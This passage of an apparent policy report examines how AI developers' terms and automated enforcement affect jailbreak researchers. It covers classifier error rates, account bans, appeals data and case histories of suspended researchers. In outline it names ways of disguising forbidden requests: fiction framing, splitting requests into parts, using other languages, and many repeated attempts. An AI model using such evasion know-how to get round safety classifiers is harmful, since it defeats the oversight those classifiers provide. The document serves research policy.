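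xAI's terms send disputes to court. Its 2025 version named the state and federal courts of Tarrant County, Texas, and PPC Land reports that the version effective 10 April 2026 requires a federal court. Fortune notes that the Northern District of Texas, the federal district xAI chose, assigns cases according to the division where someone files them, not at random as most federal courts do. This gives whoever files first some influence over the choice of judge. A researcher in Boston would also have to find a lawyer who can appear in Texas.

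### The cost of a claim that fails

Even if Henderson and Lemley are right about the law, a defendant still has to answer a weak claim. CCDH won its case in eight months, but the appeal was still pending more than three years after X sued. X and its foreign subsidiaries also sued Media Matters, a media watchdog, in three jurisdictions over an article about ads appearing next to pro-Nazi posts. Media Matters litigated in Ireland for more than a year before invoking the choice-of-court clause in X's terms in a California court (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025).

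In the US, each side normally pays its own lawyers. If getting a suit against the team dismissed took 200 hours at $500 an hour, it would cost $100,000, which could easily exceed the study's budget. A California law against suits that target protected speech lets a winning defendant recover legal fees, but the defendant has to pay them first. Because of these fees, a cautious university lawyer could advise against the study even without expecting the developer to win.

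A developer can also cite a breach of its terms in court without suing over it. In February 2024 OpenAI asked a court to dismiss parts of the New York Times's copyright suit and accused the newspaper of using "deceptive prompts that blatantly violate OpenAI's terms of use", Carrier Management (2024) reported. In the opening of the motion, reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit* (2024), OpenAI said that the Times had "paid someone to hack" its products and had needed tens of thousands of attempts. OpenAI added that normal people don't use its products in this way, according to Axios' *OpenAI says NYT "hacked" ChatGPT to produce allegedly infringing results* (2024).

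The Times disputed OpenAI's hacking claim two weeks later. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI’s Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024) reported that, according to the Times, the opening words or sentences of an article had been enough to get ChatGPT to reproduce its text. The Times also objected that OpenAI was treating the detection of copying as misconduct.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have turned the accusation into a contract claim. It made the accusation in support of a motion to dismiss, and Henderson and Lemley, writing the following year, still knew of no developer that had sought damages or an injunction over its terms. But OpenAI did use the accusation to cast doubt on the newspaper's evidence. The complaint has some merit, because an output that takes tens of thousands of attempts is weak evidence of what an ordinary user gets. Jailbreak studies, however, need many attempts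 because they look for rare failures. A researcher who gives evidence in court about a model's safeguards can expect the developer to bring up any breach of its terms.

### How exposure differs

A student working from a personal account is personally bound by the consumer terms. Few students could pay a judgment large enough to justify suing them. A ban could still hurt, especially if the student needs the account for thesis data or coursework. The university might defend a student whose project it had approved, but it would have less reason to defend one who had acted alone.

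A university that holds an API account faces more kinds of risk. If several departments share the account, a suspension over the jailbreak study could also stop a medical project or a programming class. The university has money, which makes it worth suing, but it also has lawyers and can attract public sympathy. It may be able to negotiate the contract before the study starts. For a public university, one reason to negotiate would be that some US states restrict the indemnities it can give.

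A company that sells safety tests may need access to the major models every day, and it could lose customers if it is banned from one of them. If the testing company also builds models, a developer can portray its testing as a competitor's work. A broad indemnity fits better in a business contract than in consumer terms, because a business customer may pass the service on to its own users. But a testing company may have insurance, and it has a good commercial reason to negotiate permission in advance.

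Independent researchers have to pay for their own lawyers and have no employer to vouch for them when they appeal a ban. If they earn their living from testing models, a suspension can cut off their income. A company is unlikely to sue them for damages because most have little money, but a letter threatening to sue could make them drop a study they can't afford to defend.

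## How automated enforcement selects accounts, and why it catches researchers

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, or about 63,000 a day. Staff could not have read that many users' conversations, so software must select nearly all of the accounts. Developers describe this software only in outline, and OpenAI says it leaves out details that could help attackers. Still, they have published enough to trace how a jailbreak study would pass through the main steps of enforcement.

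### How a prompt gets flagged

A classifier is a model that scores prompts, outputs or accounts for signs of a forbidden use. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) says the company's classifiers are Claude models prompted or specially trained to detect particular violations. Several can run at once during a conversation. They have to process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, without costing too much or interfering with harmless use.

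OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes one system in more detail. GPT-5.3-Codex is a model for OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, and the first that the company treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. A fast classifier decides whether text concerns cybersecurity, and OpenAI set it to catch at least 90% of the text that does. A second model then reasons about the text and assigns it to a category. Low-risk dual-use material has legitimate or educational uses but could plausibly help an attacker. High-risk dual-use material includes complex exploitation techniques and large-scale scanning for weaknesses. Harmful actions include working malware and password theft. The system can block anything in the last two categories.

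OpenAI tested the second model on deliberately hard examples labelled by cybersecurity experts, including borderline cases and jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version. On users' prompts, it caught 77.8% of what it should have caught, and only 37.1% of its flags were correct. On the model's replies, it caught 88.8%, and 24.1% of its flags were correct. OpenAI accepted the wrong flags in order to miss less. The error rate on ordinary traffic could be quite different. Ordinary traffic has fewer borderline cases, which should reduce errors, but dangerous material is also much rarer there, which lowers the share of correct flags.

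The monitor can correctly flag a user who is doing nothing wrong, because it checks whether the text belongs in a risky category. A security firm testing a client's network with the client's consent produces a lot of text in such categories. OpenAI expects the monitor to flag some important and valuable work.

### From a flag to a suspension

The developer can start by changing how the request is handled. Anthropic may steer Claude's reply by adding to its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives alongside the user's text. In a narrow set of cases, it stops Claude from replying. OpenAI may send the request to a weaker model. *Cyber Safety*, an OpenAI help page for Codex users, names GPT-5.2 as the substitute.

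Both measures can distort a study's results. If a team's prompts trigger steering, the team is testing Claude with an added instruction that most users never get. If OpenAI reroutes the prompts, the team is testing a different model. OpenAI's API logs show which model replied, so researchers can find and discard the rerouted prompts. Anthropic doesn't mention a similar notice in its description of steering.

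Flags also accumulate on the account. OpenAI tracks each account's risk over time through strikes, and experts review accounts as they escalate. According to *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, Anthropic warns API customers when violations across the whole account reach set thresholds. Anthropic also has a model summarise an account's individual interactions and then analyse the summaries together, which can expose misuse that no single conversation shows.

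Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on operations the company had shut down, shows why it wants this wider view. A group in Yemen developed missile guidance software with Claude and split the work across many sessions to hide its purpose. A procurement manager in Moscow asked for help with price quotes and tender documents, and each request seemed mundane. Anthropic concluded that he was buying goods for Russian government and defence customers.

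Once an account looks suspicious enough, OpenAI may warn the user, restrict access to its most advanced cyber capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. It relies on automated analysis and has people review certain high-risk cases. It may also act against dual-use work that isn't clearly harmful if it sees signs of malicious intent or "a pattern of escalation toward harmful outcomes". The university team's logs would show such a pattern because the team moves from plain requests to reworded ones.

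OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a relatively coarse-grained tool". It lets API customers that serve many people attach a safety identifier to each person's traffic, so that it can act against one user instead of the whole account. A university that shares an account between departments might be able to use these identifiers to keep a ban over a jailbreak study from also shutting down a medical project. The drawback is that OpenAI could then follow each researcher's prompts individually.

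Enforcement against one account can also lead to bans on others. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a group in Russia that was building software for attack drones, though the group had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. In its weapons cases, Anthropic banned every account it could link to the people involved. It doesn't explain how it links accounts, so a researcher can't easily tell whether a ban on their own account would put a colleague's at risk.

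### Why the text does not reveal the purpose

A classifier that receives only the text of a malware request will score it the same whether a researcher or a criminal sent it. Adding that the request is for research may not help, since OpenAI bans cyber activity that harms others or exceeds the user's authority even when it is "framed as testing, research, or automation".

A monitor that reads the whole account has more evidence, but much of it will count against the team. The study tests which disguises work, so the team's variants of a forbidden request may present it as fiction, break it into harmless-looking parts or hide it in another language. People who want the forbidden output use the same disguises.

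Volume makes the problem worse, because any rule that counts strikes without considering purpose puts people who send more forbidden prompts at greater risk. Suppose, for illustration, that a monitor catches only 2% of well-disguised prompts and a developer suspends accounts after five strikes. A criminal who needs 50 prompts to get his malware collects one strike on average and has about one chance in 300 of reaching five. The university team would reach five after about 250 prompts, having finished only five of its 200 requests. The full study would draw about 200 strikes.

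The team can't solve this by sending fewer prompts without weakening the study. When OpenAI invited the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, to test the safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex, the institute found a jailbreak in about ten hours of manual work. The jailbreak succeeded on roughly 78% of a set of forbidden cyber prompts when allowed up to 200 attempts, so even an invited tester relied on many attempts.

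Technical skill doesn't separate the groups well either. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that low-risk and high-risk users now differ less in technical skill than in orchestration, meaning how they organise models and tools into a larger operation. The university team's script may well look like orchestration, because it automatically generates variants, sends them and scores the replies.

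### An illustrative calculation

These numbers are illustrative, since outsiders don't know how many accounts of each kind a developer has. Suppose there are 1,000,000 accounts, of which misusers hold 100, good-faith researchers hold 200, and ordinary users hold the remaining 999,700. The classifier flags 90% of the misusers and 90% of the researchers, because their prompts look alike. It flags one ordinary user in 10,000.

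Let N be the number of accounts, M the number of misusers and R the number of researchers. Let d be the share of misusers and researchers that the classifier flags, and f the share of ordinary users that it flags by mistake. Then the share of flagged accounts that belong to misusers is

dM ÷ [dM + dR + f(N − M − R)].

The classifier flags about 370 accounts, belonging to 90 misusers, 180 researchers and about 100 ordinary users. Misusers are so rare that they account for only about 24% of the flagged accounts, even though the classifier is wrong about only one ordinary user in 10,000.

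The developer might respond by improving the classifier. If it cuts f to one in 100,000, the classifier flags only ten ordinary users, and the misusers' share rises to about 32%. Eliminating mistakes about ordinary users entirely raises the share to at most 33%, because the formula then reduces to M ÷ (M + R), or 100 out of 300. Since d cancels out of that formula, catching more of the forbidden prompts doesn't help, and even a classifier that classified content perfectly would flag two researchers for every misuser.

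The result depends heavily on the assumed mix of users. If misusers outnumbered researchers 50 to one, a perfect content classifier would be right about the user 98% of the time. That would help the developer, but the university team would still have a 90% chance of being flagged. The developer would also have less reason to believe the team's appeal.

### Signals that could separate them

A developer needs information beyond the prompt to tell researchers from misusers, and the most obvious kind is identity. OpenAI already requires some users to verify their identity or age, and may deactivate the accounts of those who don't. Verification makes it harder to return under a new name after a ban, but it reduces researchers' privacy, since the company can connect a passport to a record of forbidden prompts. It also excludes people who can't or won't provide documents, and it can let through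 criminals who have a valid passport or use someone else's.

An institutional affiliation can be better evidence of a user's purpose than a passport. A university address reveals little private information and gives the developer someone to call, but independent researchers don't have one, and it isn't conclusive for those who do. Several of the life scientists whom Anthropic blocked in 2026 appeared to be doing real institutional research. A record of past security work is also imperfect evidence. In its September report, Anthropic describes an extortionist who claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies he had broken into.

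The volume and variety of an account's prompts could help distinguish researchers from misusers. An account that sends 50 variants of each of 200 unrelated requests looks like it is running a test set, because someone who wants one weapon recipe has no need for the other 199. The developer already has this data, so using it would reveal little more about the user, though somebody must store and analyse the conversations. But spammers also send thousands of prompts, and a misuser who knew that variety counted as evidence of research could add decoys. Anthropic looks at unusual spikes in account activity as a possible sign of abuse, so a large study may attract attention before anyone notices how varied it is.

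A user's good faith depends on what they do with the output, and this would be the most informative signal. The developer can see some of it when the model works as an agent, for example whether it runs an attack and against which machine. When the model only writes text, the developer can't see what happens after the user copies the reply. Following users outside the product to find out would be a serious intrusion. A paper could show how a researcher used the output, but researchers often publish months after they collect their data, which is too late for a developer that suspends accounts within minutes.

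Combining signals can work much better than relying on one. In the illustrative example, suppose a check on identity and institution clears 80% of the flagged researchers and mistakenly clears 5% of the flagged misusers. Misusers then make up about 39% of the accounts still flagged. If the developer also uses the better classifier, which flags ten ordinary users instead of 100, that share rises to about 65%. However, the check also gives four or five misusers the developer's approval and leaves 36 researchers under suspicion, probably including many with no institution. A later section examines the programs that developers have built around such checks.

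### Errors OpenAI has acknowledged

Ordinary programmers ran into OpenAI's account-level checks soon after it launched GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. On 12 February, a paying user noticed that the tool had become slower, checked its logs, and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. The user posted the log in the thread *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). On OpenAI's own forum, a user in the thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* complained that the company was locking people out with false cybersecurity triggers.

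OpenAI acknowledged on its Codex help page that its system may occasionally flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. It expected rerouting to affect a very small portion of traffic but gave no figure. Users could regain the newer model by joining OpenAI's verified-access program, or report a mistake with a feedback command. When OpenAI wrote the page, only a test version of the command-line tool notified users of rerouting, and the company promised to extend the notices to its other software within days.

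OpenAI also planned to replace most account-level checks with checks on individual requests. This would help an ordinary programmer, because one misread prompt would no longer affect all the others. It would help the university team less, because nearly all of its prompts ask for forbidden material.

Complaints continued into the summer. *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, 2026), a blog post from August, collects user reports that words such as "token", "secrets" and "scan" set off the classifier. Some users found that a flag carried over into unrelated sessions and that logging out didn't clear it. Others couldn't complete the identity check meant to restore their access. Users can't inspect the classifier, so their theories about which words trigger it are partly guesswork.

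OpenAI made a more serious mistake in June, when "an issue caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended", according to its status page. OpenAI said it was restoring access and dealing with the effects on subscriptions and credits. Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a copy of the status notices, dates the problem to 5 June and marks it as resolved in under three hours. Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026), another copy, lists the login system, several versions of Codex and OpenAI's API among the affected services.

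A local news report, *OpenAI Admits Bug Behind Incorrect Account Suspensions and Begins Restoring Affected Users*, attributes the suspensions to an internal bug and says OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many accounts were involved or published a detailed explanation. OpenAI itself called the problem an "issue", which doesn't establish whether a classifier was at fault. A researcher who lost an account that afternoon could easily have wrongly blamed a jailbreak study.

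### The life-science users Anthropic blocked

In the biology section of its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes five cases in which it cut off users without knowing whether they meant harm. In May its classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed project would have altered the chikungunya virus to study how it spreads and evades the immune system. Such work can contribute to a vaccine or to a more dangerous virus. The applicants seemed to be civilians, but a military institute was going to do the research.

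The classifier had blocked every exchange about the application, but Anthropic investigated further and traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform sent its traffic through the United States to hide where it came from, and used a service with zero data retention, meaning the provider doesn't keep the conversations. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, but the operator was back within days.

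In another case, a researcher spent several weeks planning bird flu experiments with Claude, connecting through an American server and using a privacy-focused email provider. Anthropic's safeguards kept this user on its weakest models. The safeguards did little to stop two researchers who worked on venoms and toxins, because Anthropic had designed its biology classifier mainly to keep novices from making known weapons. One of them had told Claude to describe a toxin and a viral protein vaguely in progress reports. Anthropic banned these accounts for evading its regional restrictions.

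Anthropic describes the people involved as working scientists and does not assert that they intended harm. It gives several reasons for acting anyway. Users who announce a malicious purpose tend to be unsophisticated, while capable ones can present the same work as medicine. Even a sincere user may not know what the work is for. Anthropic's example is Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* reports that the company chose to be overly cautious because of the possible consequences. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the case "an incredibly nuanced situation".

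This is a reasonable argument when one mistake could contribute to a pandemic. It is weaker for most of what jailbreak researchers test, such as insults or instructions for picking a lock, where the possible harm is far smaller. Outsiders also can't check Anthropic's judgment, because it withheld the researchers' names, institutions and countries, partly to avoid exposing people who may be innocent to harm.

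Anthropic had firmer grounds than suspicion in these cases, because all five involved users who got round its regional restrictions. It could establish that without knowing why they wanted the biology. The university team, working in a supported country under its own name, hasn't broken that rule. But to protect the university's main account, a cautious researcher might open a new one with a random address and connect through a VPN, which hides a user's location. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, the combination of sensitive work and concealment persuaded Anthropic to act, and this researcher would show both.

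Anthropic acknowledges that nobody can reliably identify intent in highly technical dual-use work, so a classifier can't allow beneficial uses while blocking harmful ones. When it reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### Appeals and published figures

Anthropic's users can appeal a ban by logging in with the banned account and filling out a form, after which its Safeguards team can investigate. The company warns that responses to appeals are taking longer than usual. People with banned individual accounts can still export their data, though Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation. The company seems most likely to withhold the model's forbidden replies, which a jailbreak study needs.

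OpenAI emails a link for appeals and has a separate form for people who can't find the email. The form has fields for the user and organisation IDs and any relevant context about how the person used the service.

Appeals work best for people who didn't do what the developer thinks they did. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter who posts as tanwe described losing a ChatGPT account after pasting in the CVs of security specialists, which mentioned penetration testing and exploit development. Tanwe says OpenAI rejected the appeal with a standard message and refused to consider another. After tanwe complained on OpenAI's forum, a staff member moved the matter to a private support ticket. The story rests on tanwe's word, but if it is accurate, a reviewer who read the prompts should have seen the mistake quickly.

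The university team would find it harder to appeal, because it did send prompts asking for forbidden material. If it explains that the prompts were for research, it confirms the breach and asks for an exception that the policy doesn't promise. A sympathetic reviewer might grant one, but a reviewer who checks only whether the classifier labeled the prompts correctly would uphold the ban.

Anthropic has published figures on bans and appeals since 2024. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) gives the figures for the second half of that first year. No AI Lockout, a campaign against wrongful account closures, reproduces the appeal and reversal numbers for the second half of 2025.

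| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

In the first half of 2025, the number of bans dropped to 690,000 and users filed 35,000 appeals, according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025). The jump in 2026 is very recent. Bans rose almost eightfold in six months, and the share of successful appeals roughly tripled. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or its reviewers may have become more generous, and the totals are consistent with either explanation.

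The overturned bans amount to 0.4% of all bans in the first half of 2026, but the true error rate could be higher or lower. Many wrongly banned users may never appeal, particularly if they can open another account or switch to a rival product. Reviewers can also wrongly uphold or overturn a ban. The totals include bans for breaching the terms of service and regional restrictions as well as the usage policy, so they count people who never sent a harmful prompt.

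Anthropic received about 2,200 appeals a day in that period. At ten minutes each, reading them would take about 46 people working eight hours a day, seven days a week. A company of Anthropic's size could afford that, but ten minutes is not long to judge a study of 10,000 prompts, and the reviewer would also have to check whether the people behind it are who they claim to be.

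## Suspensions and warnings on record

Anthropic's totals count bans in the millions but don't show how many of the banned users were testing a model's safeguards. Most public information about such bans comes from people who lost their accounts and complained. The best-attested cases are the few in which the developer or one of its employees has commented publicly. More often, the evidence is a screenshot or quotation of the developer's email, or only the user's word. A screenshot can be faked, and a genuine one usually shows that the developer acted but not why. The cause might even be a bug, like the one that affected OpenAI accounts in June 2026.

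### Midjourney's bans in 2023 and 2024

Reid Southen is a concept artist who has worked on films including *The Hunger Games*. In December 2023 he typed short prompts about well-known films into a test version of Midjourney, an image generator, and got pictures nearly identical to stills from those films. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, wrote about it the next day. According to him, Midjourney had revoked Southen's access and wiped his history before the day was over.

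The two men then tested Midjourney together for two weeks. In *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*, Marcus and Southen reported that it produced hundreds of recognisable film and game characters, many from prompts that named neither the character nor the film. The word "screencap" alone produced images that closely resembled film frames. Midjourney banned Southen again after he opened a new account and posted more results. He opened two more accounts to finish the project and lost both, with no refund of his subscription fees. Longpre and colleagues put the cost of such repeated suspensions in the hundreds of dollars, and say blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it harder to open new accounts.

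Midjourney gave Southen no justification, according to Longpre and colleagues. Just before Christmas it apparently added a rule against using the service "to try to violate the intellectual property rights of others", with legal action or a permanent ban as possible penalties. Marcus and Southen thought the rule might discourage or even prevent tests like theirs. The word "try" makes the rule broad, because a researcher who checks whether the model will copy a still from a film could breach it even if the model doesn't. But any company worried about lawsuits from film studios would want such a rule, even if no one had been testing its product.

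All of this evidence comes from Southen and people who worked with him. He also co-wrote Longpre and colleagues' paper, so that paper doesn't independently confirm his story. Still, he used his own name, and their accounts agree with one another. The reason for the bans is less certain. Marcus called the first one retaliation, and the timing fits, but a moderator who simply objected to pictures of film characters might have acted just as quickly. The later bans are easier to explain, since Southen kept coming back after Midjourney removed him.

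At least two other people lost Midjourney accounts after publicising what its filters let through. In 2023 Justin T. Brown, a video editor and political satirist in Los Angeles, spent a little over an hour making realistic images of Donald Trump, Barack Obama, Joe Biden and other politicians cheating on their partners. He wanted to warn people how easily AI could produce such fakes, according to PetaPixel's *Artist Banned by Midjourney Over Fake ‘Photos’ of Cheating Politicians* (2023). The Daily Dot quoted his post about the ban, in which he described a jailbreak, writing that Midjourney had some safeguards but "you can get around them with creative prompting or repeated requests". But he also published the fake images of real people, which a careful researcher would have held back, so Midjourney had a stronger case for banning him than for banning Southen.

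In early 2024, Tim Boucher, an independent AI researcher in Canada, was making pictures for a book when the prompt "dystopian resort" accidentally got past Midjourney's filters and produced nudity, which the platform forbids. The Debrief's *Whistleblower Who Exposed Midjourney’s Nude Image Generation Banned From Platform* reports that the outlet then ran tests with his support and easily got nude images from the words "beach party". Less than 24 hours later, Midjourney banned him without giving a reason. Boucher emailed to ask for a refund and his old images, and cited Canadian privacy law to request the company's data on him and its reason for the ban. Midjourney hadn't answered him or The Debrief when the article came out.

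Two news outlets reproduced the flaw. The Daily Dot opened its own account and got nudity from "scantily clad beach party photos" without setting off the filter. Boucher wrote that he would have accepted the ban if Midjourney had then fixed the problem. The evidence for the ban itself is mainly his account of the message he received. Midjourney acknowledged in its guidelines that innocent prompts sometimes produce forbidden images, but it told users to delete them, which gave it a possible ground for the ban.

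### OpenAI's warnings over o1's hidden reasoning

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, models that reason step by step before answering but don't show users the raw reasoning. Enthusiasts immediately tried to expose it with jailbreaks and prompt injections, according to 80 Level, a website for digital artists and game developers.

OpenAI sent some users a warning by email. PC Gamer quoted the email, in which OpenAI told them to "halt this activity" and threatened that after further violations they might lose access to "GPT-4o with Reasoning", a name for the new models. Frank Landymore of Futurism reported that OpenAI had flagged the requests for "attempting to circumvent safeguards". An X user called thebes claimed to get the warning just for using the words "reasoning trace". If so, OpenAI's system was probably reacting to particular words, and an innocent question about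 how the model worked could have triggered it. Marco Figueroa of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also received a warning.

The threatened penalty was mild, since a user who lost the new models could have kept the rest of the account. But on its help page about warnings, OpenAI says that continued violations may lead to permanent deactivation. It advises users to avoid prompts that may result in disallowed content, which a jailbreak researcher can't do without abandoning the study. It is unclear whether anyone warned in 2024 later lost access.

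The evidence for these warnings is fairly strong, because several people reported receiving them and journalists quoted the wording. The news coverage is weaker evidence than it seems, because the outlets were following a single report by Ars Technica.

The warnings also show how broadly OpenAI can interpret "safeguards". Hiding the raw reasoning may prevent some harm, because the model could write things there that it would leave out of an answer. It also makes the model harder for competitors to copy. Someone who asked to see the reasoning may have been merely curious, but OpenAI accused them of the same violation as someone who wanted a weapon recipe.

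### Pliny's one-day suspension

Pliny the Liberator is the pseudonym of a well-known jailbreaker who publishes ways to bypass the safeguards of new models, often soon after their release. In April 2025, OpenAI suspended Pliny's account and reinstated it the same day.

This case is the closest to the university team's work, but the evidence is thin. It consists mainly of Pliny's own posts, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have explained either decision publicly. The suspension may have been an automated response that somebody at the company noticed and reversed. OpenAI may also have preferred to have Pliny's jailbreaks in the open, where it could study and fix them.

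OpenAI chose to restore the account of Pliny, who was famous for breaking its rules. Pliny had broken them openly before the suspension, which fits Longpre and colleagues' 2024 observation that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. Other researchers can't rely on the same leniency, because OpenAI hasn't promised it to anyone.

### The doctoral student whose warning OpenAI withdrew

In an unverified forum post titled *Help! Banned (API + everything) > OpenAI Recognized Their Error*, apparently written in 2026, a self-described doctoral student in LLM security describes losing access to ChatGPT and OpenAI's API. The student was studying how to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and what the post calls "theoretical propagation dynamics". According to the post, OpenAI's system flagged the prompts for "Cyber Abuse" and deactivated the account. The student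 also lost access to prepaid credits and more than two years of conversations, including research data and personal medical information.

The student appealed and almost immediately received an automated message saying the decision was final. Hours later, according to the post, a specialist at OpenAI read the research logs and sent an email that included the sentence "We have determined that we incorrectly issued a warning on your account." The account stayed locked, and OpenAI did not answer the student's replies. An OpenAI staff member eventually responded on the forum, promised to look into it, and closed the thread to continue the conversation in a private support ticket, whose outcome is unknown.

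The student blames a software fault, in which the automated decision kept overriding the human one. That is plausible, but the quoted sentence withdraws only a warning and doesn't mention the deactivation. OpenAI may have treated the two as separate decisions and reversed only the warning. Only OpenAI can check the ticket numbers the student gives. It is also unclear whether any of the prompts were meant to bypass a safeguard, since research on sycophancy doesn't usually require that.

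If the story is accurate, persuading a reviewer that the work was legitimate research wasn't enough to get the account back. The university team could have the same problem, particularly if different parts of the company handle warnings and deactivations.

### log4j and the Samsung television

A security researcher who posts as log4j thought the advertisements on his 2025 Samsung television were suspiciously well targeted. He wanted to examine its firmware, the software built into the set, but Samsung had encrypted it, so he opened the television, connected to ports on the circuit board and gained full control. In October 2026 he published his findings, which included an always-on voice service and a feature that recognised what was on the screen. Nobody had independently verified them when the Vietnamese news site CafeF covered the story.

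About two days later, on 23 October, OpenAI closed his account. CafeF's *Chuyên gia bảo mật bị OpenAI khóa tài khoản "oan* (2026) reports that the company's email cited "Cyber Abuse" without naming any specific activity, and included an appeal button. log4j said he lost about $500 and some usage-limit resets he had saved up. He insisted that he had never used OpenAI's models to find or exploit vulnerabilities and had only reverse-engineered software on his own machine, taking finished programs apart to see how they worked.

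It isn't certain that the television caused the ban, though most coverage assumed it did. log4j's post announcing the ban didn't mention the television, and in another reply he spoke only of working with various program files. By 28 October OpenAI hadn't confirmed what it had flagged, according to Kiến Thức, another Vietnamese outlet.

Meanwhile, an OpenAI engineer, Tarun Gogineni, had commented on the wider complaints. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* reports his view that people shouldn't lose their accounts simply for reverse-engineering devices. He said that the blocks were largely accidental, that OpenAI was fixing the problem, and that Codex didn't prohibit reverse engineering.

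On 3 November, 11 days after the ban, log4j posted a screenshot of an email in which OpenAI apologised, admitted it had "incorrectly deactivated" his access and said it had restored the account. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (Xinzhiyuan) covered the reversal in *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026). It notes that OpenAI mentioned neither reverse engineering nor any change of policy in the email. Even so, it concludes that OpenAI has officially approved reverse engineering for anything short of an attack, partly because an OpenAI researcher replied "Good" to news that the company had lifted a ban on it. That is too much to infer from one word on social media. Clear written guidance would be much safer to rely on, and a user had asked OpenAI on 24 October for such guidance on whether people could use an ordinary account to take full control of their own devices.

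The screenshot and Gogineni's public remarks make this the best attested of the suspensions, although Gogineni was discussing the restrictions in general.

log4j wasn't doing jailbreak research. By his account, he used the model as a tool for examining another company's product, and he wasn't testing the model's own safeguards. His case still bears on the subject because OpenAI gave him the same "Cyber Abuse" label as the doctoral student. If its system can mistake someone taking apart his own television for an attacker, it is even more likely to flag the university team, which really is asking for forbidden material.

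OpenAI could also restore log4j's account without making an exception, because reverse engineering was allowed, at least according to Gogineni. The team, however, would be asking for an exception.

### Cases at Anthropic and Google

Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Midjourney and Inflection, the company behind the chatbot Pi, had suspended accounts during public-interest research. They thought Midjourney had done so most often. They withheld the details of most cases to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't tell how many there were, what the researchers had done, or whether they got their accounts back.

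A better-known suspension at Anthropic, that of Peter Steinberger, was unrelated to testing safeguards. Steinberger created OpenClaw, a platform for AI agents that people control through messaging apps. In April 2026 he posted an email in which Anthropic revoked his access to Claude, citing an investigation of "suspicious signals" that indicated a violation of its usage policy. A few hours later he announced that he had his account back. Mint's *Anthropic blocks OpenClaw's founder from accessing Claude AI, reverses decision in hours* reports that Anthropic gave no official reason. Steinberger suspected he had triggered the ban while trying to get a Claude feature working with OpenClaw. Anthropic had announced earlier that week that it was barring such platforms because of the strain on its infrastructure.

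In its email, Anthropic cited signals of a violation, which suggests the company was already acting on suspicion before its November 2026 policy expressly allowed it to.

Google also closed accounts over OpenClaw, according to users of Antigravity, Google's programming tool. In a post on Google's developer forum, *$250/mo Ultra Subscriber Banned Without Warning*, a customer complained of losing access for violating the terms without a warning email or grace period, and pointed to other threads with similar complaints. These people were using an outside tool with their subscriptions and weren't doing research. But someone who runs a jailbreak study through an unapproved tool could lose an account for using the tool and wrongly blame the jailbreaks.

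### Which bans were reversed

| Case | Developer | Was the user testing safeguards? | Outcome | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown, 2023 | Midjourney | Got round filters to make a public warning | No known reversal | His post and press reports |
| Southen, 2023–24 | Midjourney | Tested for copied images | Repeated bans, no refunds | Southen and his co-authors |
| Boucher, 2024 | Midjourney | Showed a gap in a filter | No reply when reported | His word; outlets reproduced the flaw |
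| o1 users, 2024 | OpenAI | Some tried to expose hidden reasoning | Warnings; later action unknown | Emails quoted in the press |
| Pliny, 2025 | OpenAI | Known for jailbreaks; reason for ban unknown | Restored the same day | Mainly Pliny's posts |
| Doctoral student, 2026 | OpenAI | Unclear | Warning withdrawn, account locked at last report | Unverified forum post |
| Steinberger, 2026 | Anthropic | No | Restored within hours | Screenshot of the ban email and his posts |
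| log4j, 2026 | OpenAI | No | Restored after 11 days | Screenshots and an engineer's remarks |

Three of these people got their accounts back, and only Pliny was known for testing safeguards. None of the eight cases involves a developer banning a university team during a large jailbreak study. Some of Longpre and colleagues' anonymous cases may, but nobody can use them to estimate how often such bans happen.

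Pliny, Steinberger and log4j all had an audience, and publicity probably helped them. Steinberger may also have had a useful contact, because before the ban he had been discussing a related technical problem with someone he called Boris, apparently an Anthropic employee. Longpre and colleagues describe a similar advantage in researcher access programs, where there was a strong impression that knowing people at OpenAI helped applicants.

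Publicity didn't help Southen or Boucher, however. Both had drawn attention to a flaw in Midjourney's product, and giving them their accounts back wouldn't have fixed it. Users complaining about log4j's ban were asking OpenAI to correct a mistake, which it could do by restoring one account. All the known reversals were also at OpenAI and Anthropic, and came at least a year after Midjourney's bans. There are too few cases to tell whether the company, the date or the kind of complaint mattered most.

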